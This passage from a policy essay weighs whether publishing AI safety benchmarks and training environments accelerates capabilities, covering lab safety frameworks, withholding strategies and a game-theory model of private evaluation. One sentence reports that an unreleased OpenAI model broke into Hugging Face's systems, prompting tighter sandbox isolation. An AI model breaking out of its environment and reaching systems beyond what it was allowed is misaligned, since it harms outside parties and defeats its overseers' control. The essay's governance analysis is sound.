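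### What the companies' policies cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability. Its examples include frontier models, agents (including some that only OpenAI staff use), and changes such as releasing a model's weights. They do not include publishing a dataset or a training environment. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified to help carry out an earlier version of this policy, but the current version would not clearly require a review before OpenAI published a similar benchmark.

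This gap matters because OpenAI treats faster AI research as a danger in itself. Its policy tracks "AI self-improvement" alongside weapons and hacking. A model reaches the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. One sign of the Critical level is that, for several months, a generation of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI would then have to halt development until it had specified strong enough safeguards. But under the policy OpenAI measures what its own systems can do, so a public benchmark that helped every developer build better research agents could bring the Critical level closer without triggering a review.

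OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, also covers only frontier models. It lists training data among the assets that OpenAI protects from theft, but has no rule about deliberately releasing datasets, benchmarks or environments. OpenAI (2026) said the older policy remained the foundation of its approach.

That August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the older policy after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models and stricter isolation for the systems in which models run code. These measures affect training environments,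 but they address the risk that a model will break out of one, not the risk that a published environment will help other developers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also sets its thresholds by what AI systems can do. Anthropic's models would reach one threshold if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research had plausibly doubled the rate of progress. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is likewise based on levels of model capability.

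OpenAI and Anthropic have rules about what to leave out of their safety reports. OpenAI promises to publish the scope and results of its tests for major deployments, but may redact or summarise them to protect safety or its intellectual property. Anthropic redacts sensitive details, for example about its training methods. When METR assessed Anthropic's research in October 2026, the company removed material that it said could accelerate other developers. Concern about acceleration therefore influences what Anthropic publishes, but the company also has a commercial reason to keep such details from competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive counted.

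### What governments, funders and reviewers ask

Coefficient Giving asks for partly private benchmarks and for tests of specific dangers. The UK AI Security Institute has been more open with its testing software, Inspect. Inspect makes any compatible benchmark easier to run thousands of times, though it gives developers no new answers to learn because it is not itself a set of tasks. The institute also funded two *LeanPRM* researchers through the Alignment Project. A funder that looks only at a project's purpose would miss how useful a dataset like *LeanPRM* is to other developers.

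Academic advice on designing safety benchmarks focuses on whether they measure safety well. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and offered ten recommendations and a checklist. Only 72 came with a statement of which risks they left out, and 166 relied mainly or entirely on the share of attempts that passed or failed, which ignores how serious each failure is.

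The ten recommendations fall into three groups: covering more kinds of risk, estimating how likely and how severe a harm is, and connecting scores to real-world harm. None of them addresses how a developer could use the benchmark after its release. Yu and colleagues do warn about contamination and about developers gaming a fixed measure, but their aim there is to keep the scores meaningful. A benchmark could avoid both problems and still be very useful for training models.

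The first recommendation is that makers write down a benchmark's blind spots. They could also state there whether a program can grade the tasks without human help, and what else an open model gets better at when it trains on them. Finding out what else improves requires a training experiment, which the Center for AI Safety's correlation test can't replace.

### Five ways to release less

Makers worried about acceleration can withhold part of a release. The table shows how five common precautions affect the four channels through which a release can speed up capabilities.

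| Precaution | A score to raise | Training data | A training environment | Attention and investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary string | Open | Blocks accidental use | Open | Open |
| Held-out set | Open | Blocked for private tasks | Blocked for private tasks | Open |
| Sharing only with evaluators | Open if scores are public | Blocked | Blocked unless the method is public | Open if scores are public |
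| Publishing a sample | Open | Reduced | Reduced, but others can copy the format | Open |
| Delay | Postponed | Postponed | Postponed | Postponed |

Canary strings help developers filter a benchmark out of their training text. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on the files. Canary strings take almost no effort to add, but they depend on developers' cooperation, so they can't stop a developer who wants to train on the tasks. They also fail when somebody copies a question to another website without the string.

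A held-out set of questions works even if developers don't cooperate, as long as the questions stay secret. Keeping them secret is hard because an evaluator who tests a model on its developer's servers has to send the questions there. Developers can also train for a type of task without seeing the questions, as METR's published task descriptions would have let them do.

Keeping a test private also sacrifices some accuracy and trust. A small private set, such as FrontierMath's 50 held-out problems, gives noisy scores, and fewer people can check it for mistakes. Researchers at FutureHouse could challenge the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam because the questions were public.

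If makers share a test only with trusted evaluators, developers can't download it to train on. But developers can still compete over published scores, and investors can still get excited about them. Keeping the scores secret would prevent this, but then the public would learn nothing, and informing the public is the main reason Christiano gave for accepting some acceleration. A compromise is to publish only whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. A yes-or-no result is harder to compete over than a ranking, though outsiders would also learn less about how fast models are approaching the threshold.

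Evaluators can also work on site at the developer. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from a secure on-site workspace. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and when the assessors can publish. It could give evaluators much better evidence than a public benchmark, without giving other developers any tasks. But the public then depends on a few organisations that work inside the company they are assessing.

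Publishing only a sample lets outsiders judge how hard and realistic the tasks are. It works best when the danger lies in particular questions, as with the sensitive biology questions left out of WMDP, but much less well when the valuable part is the method for making tasks. For instance, a skilled team could have learned much of SWE-bench's method from a few examples and a good description.

Delaying release affects all four channels temporarily, but it also delays the safety benefits. It makes the most sense when defenders can use the extra time, as they can when someone finds a weakness in a cipher, and the least for a test that will soon be too easy for models, such as METR's enlarged set of tasks.

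### When withholding tasks at random helps

An evaluator may also want to keep tasks private so that developers improve at more things. *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues from Stanford and Harvard, uses game theory to show when this works.

Their model has one evaluator and one developer. The evaluator wants AI to do well on every task that matters to society, weighted by importance, but knows only some of those tasks. The developer cares only about its score and may know of tasks that the evaluator has missed. The evaluator first announces how it will choose the tasks and calculate the score. The developer then builds its AI system, and the evaluator tests it.

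If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on any others. Truong and colleagues prove that no such list can guarantee the best result for society when the evaluator is unaware of some tasks. They also consider an evaluator who scores the model on one task drawn at random from a private set, so the developer has to prepare for every task it thinks the set might contain.

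In an example with invented numbers, society cares equally about English and Swahili, but the evaluator has only English tasks. The developer has 100 units of effort, and its score in each language is ten times the square root of the effort it spends on that language. If the English test is public, the developer spends all its effort on English and scores 100 in English and 0 in Swahili, an average of 50.

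Now suppose the test is private, and the developer thinks the task has a 60% chance of being in English and a 40% chance of being in Swahili. It does best by spending about 69 units on English and 31 on Swahili. Its model then scores about 83 in English and 55 in Swahili, an average of 69, close to the best possible average of 71. The evaluator gets a better Swahili model even though it has no Swahili tasks, because the developer overestimates what the evaluator knows.

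The general result puts a limit on how far the developer's choice can fall short of the best one:

$$\text{shortfall}\le 4B\cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu,\tilde\pi)$$

Here $\mu$ is the true importance of each task and $\tilde\pi$ is the developer's belief about what the test will contain. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two. In the example it is 0.1, because each language is off by ten percentage points. $B$ is the largest gap between any two models' scores on any task, here 100 points. The formula therefore guarantees a shortfall of no more than 40 points, while the actual shortfall is about 1.4. The formula is less useful for predicting a score than for showing what matters, which is how close the developer's beliefs are to society's needs.

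The advantage shrinks when the evaluator repeats the test, because the developer sees which tasks come up. Using more tasks each time makes the score less noisy but reveals more. If the evaluator reveals $k$ tasks in each of $t$ rounds, out of $N$ tasks that matter, the limit on the shortfall grows in proportion to

$$\frac{kt}{kt+N}$$

With 400 tasks in all, revealing four per round brings this fraction to 9% after ten rounds. Revealing 32 per round brings it to 44%, but makes the scores about a third as noisy. This calculation assumes the developer starts with accurate beliefs about what society needs and gradually replaces them with the test's biases.

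The evaluator can recover by finding and filling the gaps in its test, for example after users report failures that the test did not predict. Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and an evaluator who knew only four of the eight skills involved. The shortfall kept growing if the evaluator never corrected the test, but rose and then fell if it did. Results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and rarely updated the test, which they think describes many benchmarks today. Updating is slow, though. HELM, a large public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, while researchers elsewhere produced hundreds a year.

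This is a good argument for keeping tests of safe behaviour private, because developers who can't predict which kinds of dishonesty a test covers have a reason to reduce all of them. But the evaluator in this model gains because the AI gets better at more things, while the developer works as hard as before. If the hidden tasks measured skill at AI research, and developers wanted high scores, withholding the tasks would make the test more accurate, but it would also encourage broader research skill and could speed up AI capabilities even more.

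### One release decision, worked through

The following numbers are illustrative. A safety group has built a training environment. If nobody else would ever supply anything similar, publishing it would bring safety research forward by 4 days and AI capabilities forward by 10. The group gives a day of each the same weight. If developers would have supplied a share $s$ of the acceleration anyway, then

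$$\text{net gain in days}=4-10(1-s)$$

| Share developers would have supplied anyway | Acceleration the release causes | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 days | gain of 2 days |
| 60% | 4 days | break even |
| 40% | 6 days | loss of 2 days |

The environment is the same in every row, and so are its makers' intentions. Only the guess about what developers would have done changes.

The group also has to ask how much of the safety benefit other researchers would have produced anyway. If they would have supplied half of it, the release adds only 2 days of safety progress and breaks even only at an 80% share. The result depends just as much on weighting safety progress and acceleration equally. If a day of safety progress is worth two days of acceleration, the 4 days count as 8 and the release breaks even at 20%.

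Publishing part of the work may be better than publishing all or none of it. Suppose the group publishes enough for other safety researchers to use but keeps most of the tasks private. Suppose also that this preserves 3 of the 4 days of safety progress and cuts the acceleration from 10 days to 4. With a share of 40%, the group gains 0.6 days instead of losing 2. With a share of 80%, it gains 2.2 days, slightly more than it would by publishing everything.

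If the group thinks 40% and 80% are equally likely, its expected gain from a full release is zero. But if it learned which was right before deciding, it would release in one case and hold back in the other, gaining an average of 1 day. So even a rough estimate of the share could be worth some effort.

### Estimating what developers would have done

One way to estimate how much a new environment would add to capabilities is to train the same open model on it and on the best existing substitute. Published results on SWE-bench Verified allow a rough version of this comparison. Training a Qwen model on 491 successful attempts from SWE-Gym raised its score by 13.6 points, while training the same model on 500 attempts from the later SWE-smith raised it by 21.4 points. By this measure, developers could already get about 64% of SWE-smith's gain from SWE-Gym.

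The true share could well be higher. SWE-smith's examples came from a stronger model, which may explain part of its advantage, and large companies may have had better environments of their own. But the comparison leaves out that SWE-smith also gave developers a cheap way to make many more tasks. Benchmark points also don't convert neatly into days of progress. Still, an estimate like this is better than asserting that somebody would have built the environment anyway.

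At the prices Barber and Denain heard, 500 tasks would cost a developer between $100,000 and $1 million, which is little for a leading AI company but a great deal for a university group. The share is therefore probably much higher for the leading companies than for developers of open models, and a group should estimate the two separately. However, a low price shows only that a company could have bought a substitute, and none would have been for sale if nobody else had thought of the method.

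A group could also ask people who build environments inside AI companies. They know most about what their employers already have, but confidentiality may prevent them from answering, and they have a stake in saying that a release makes no difference. Independent forecasters have less of a stake but know less. In its survey, Open Philanthropy asked for an overall verdict on its benchmark programme. A group that asked respondents for the share instead could later compare the answers with what developers released.

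When a similar environment comes out soon after a release, its makers may have copied the first one and might have taken much longer without it. Environments that were already under way at the time of the release are better evidence of how soon others would have built one anyway.

OpenAI's policy on dangerous models allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously and judge that relaxing them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. A group that justifies releasing a training environment by saying it would have appeared anyway could likewise be expected to name the substitute and publish its reasoning. This would rule out some harmless releases, because the group may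 be unable to name a substitute that is nearly finished but not yet public.

The share of acceleration to count as unavoidable also depends on who is deciding. Anthropic says it can't commit on its own to following its recommendations for the whole industry, because if a careful company stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. Safety groups can reason the same way about each other. Suppose that in the 80% case, developers would have supplied 50% of the acceleration and other safety groups the remaining 30%. A group acting alone gains 2 days by releasing its environment. But if all the groups could agree to hold back, only the developers' 50% would be unavoidable, and by the same formula a release would lose 1 day.
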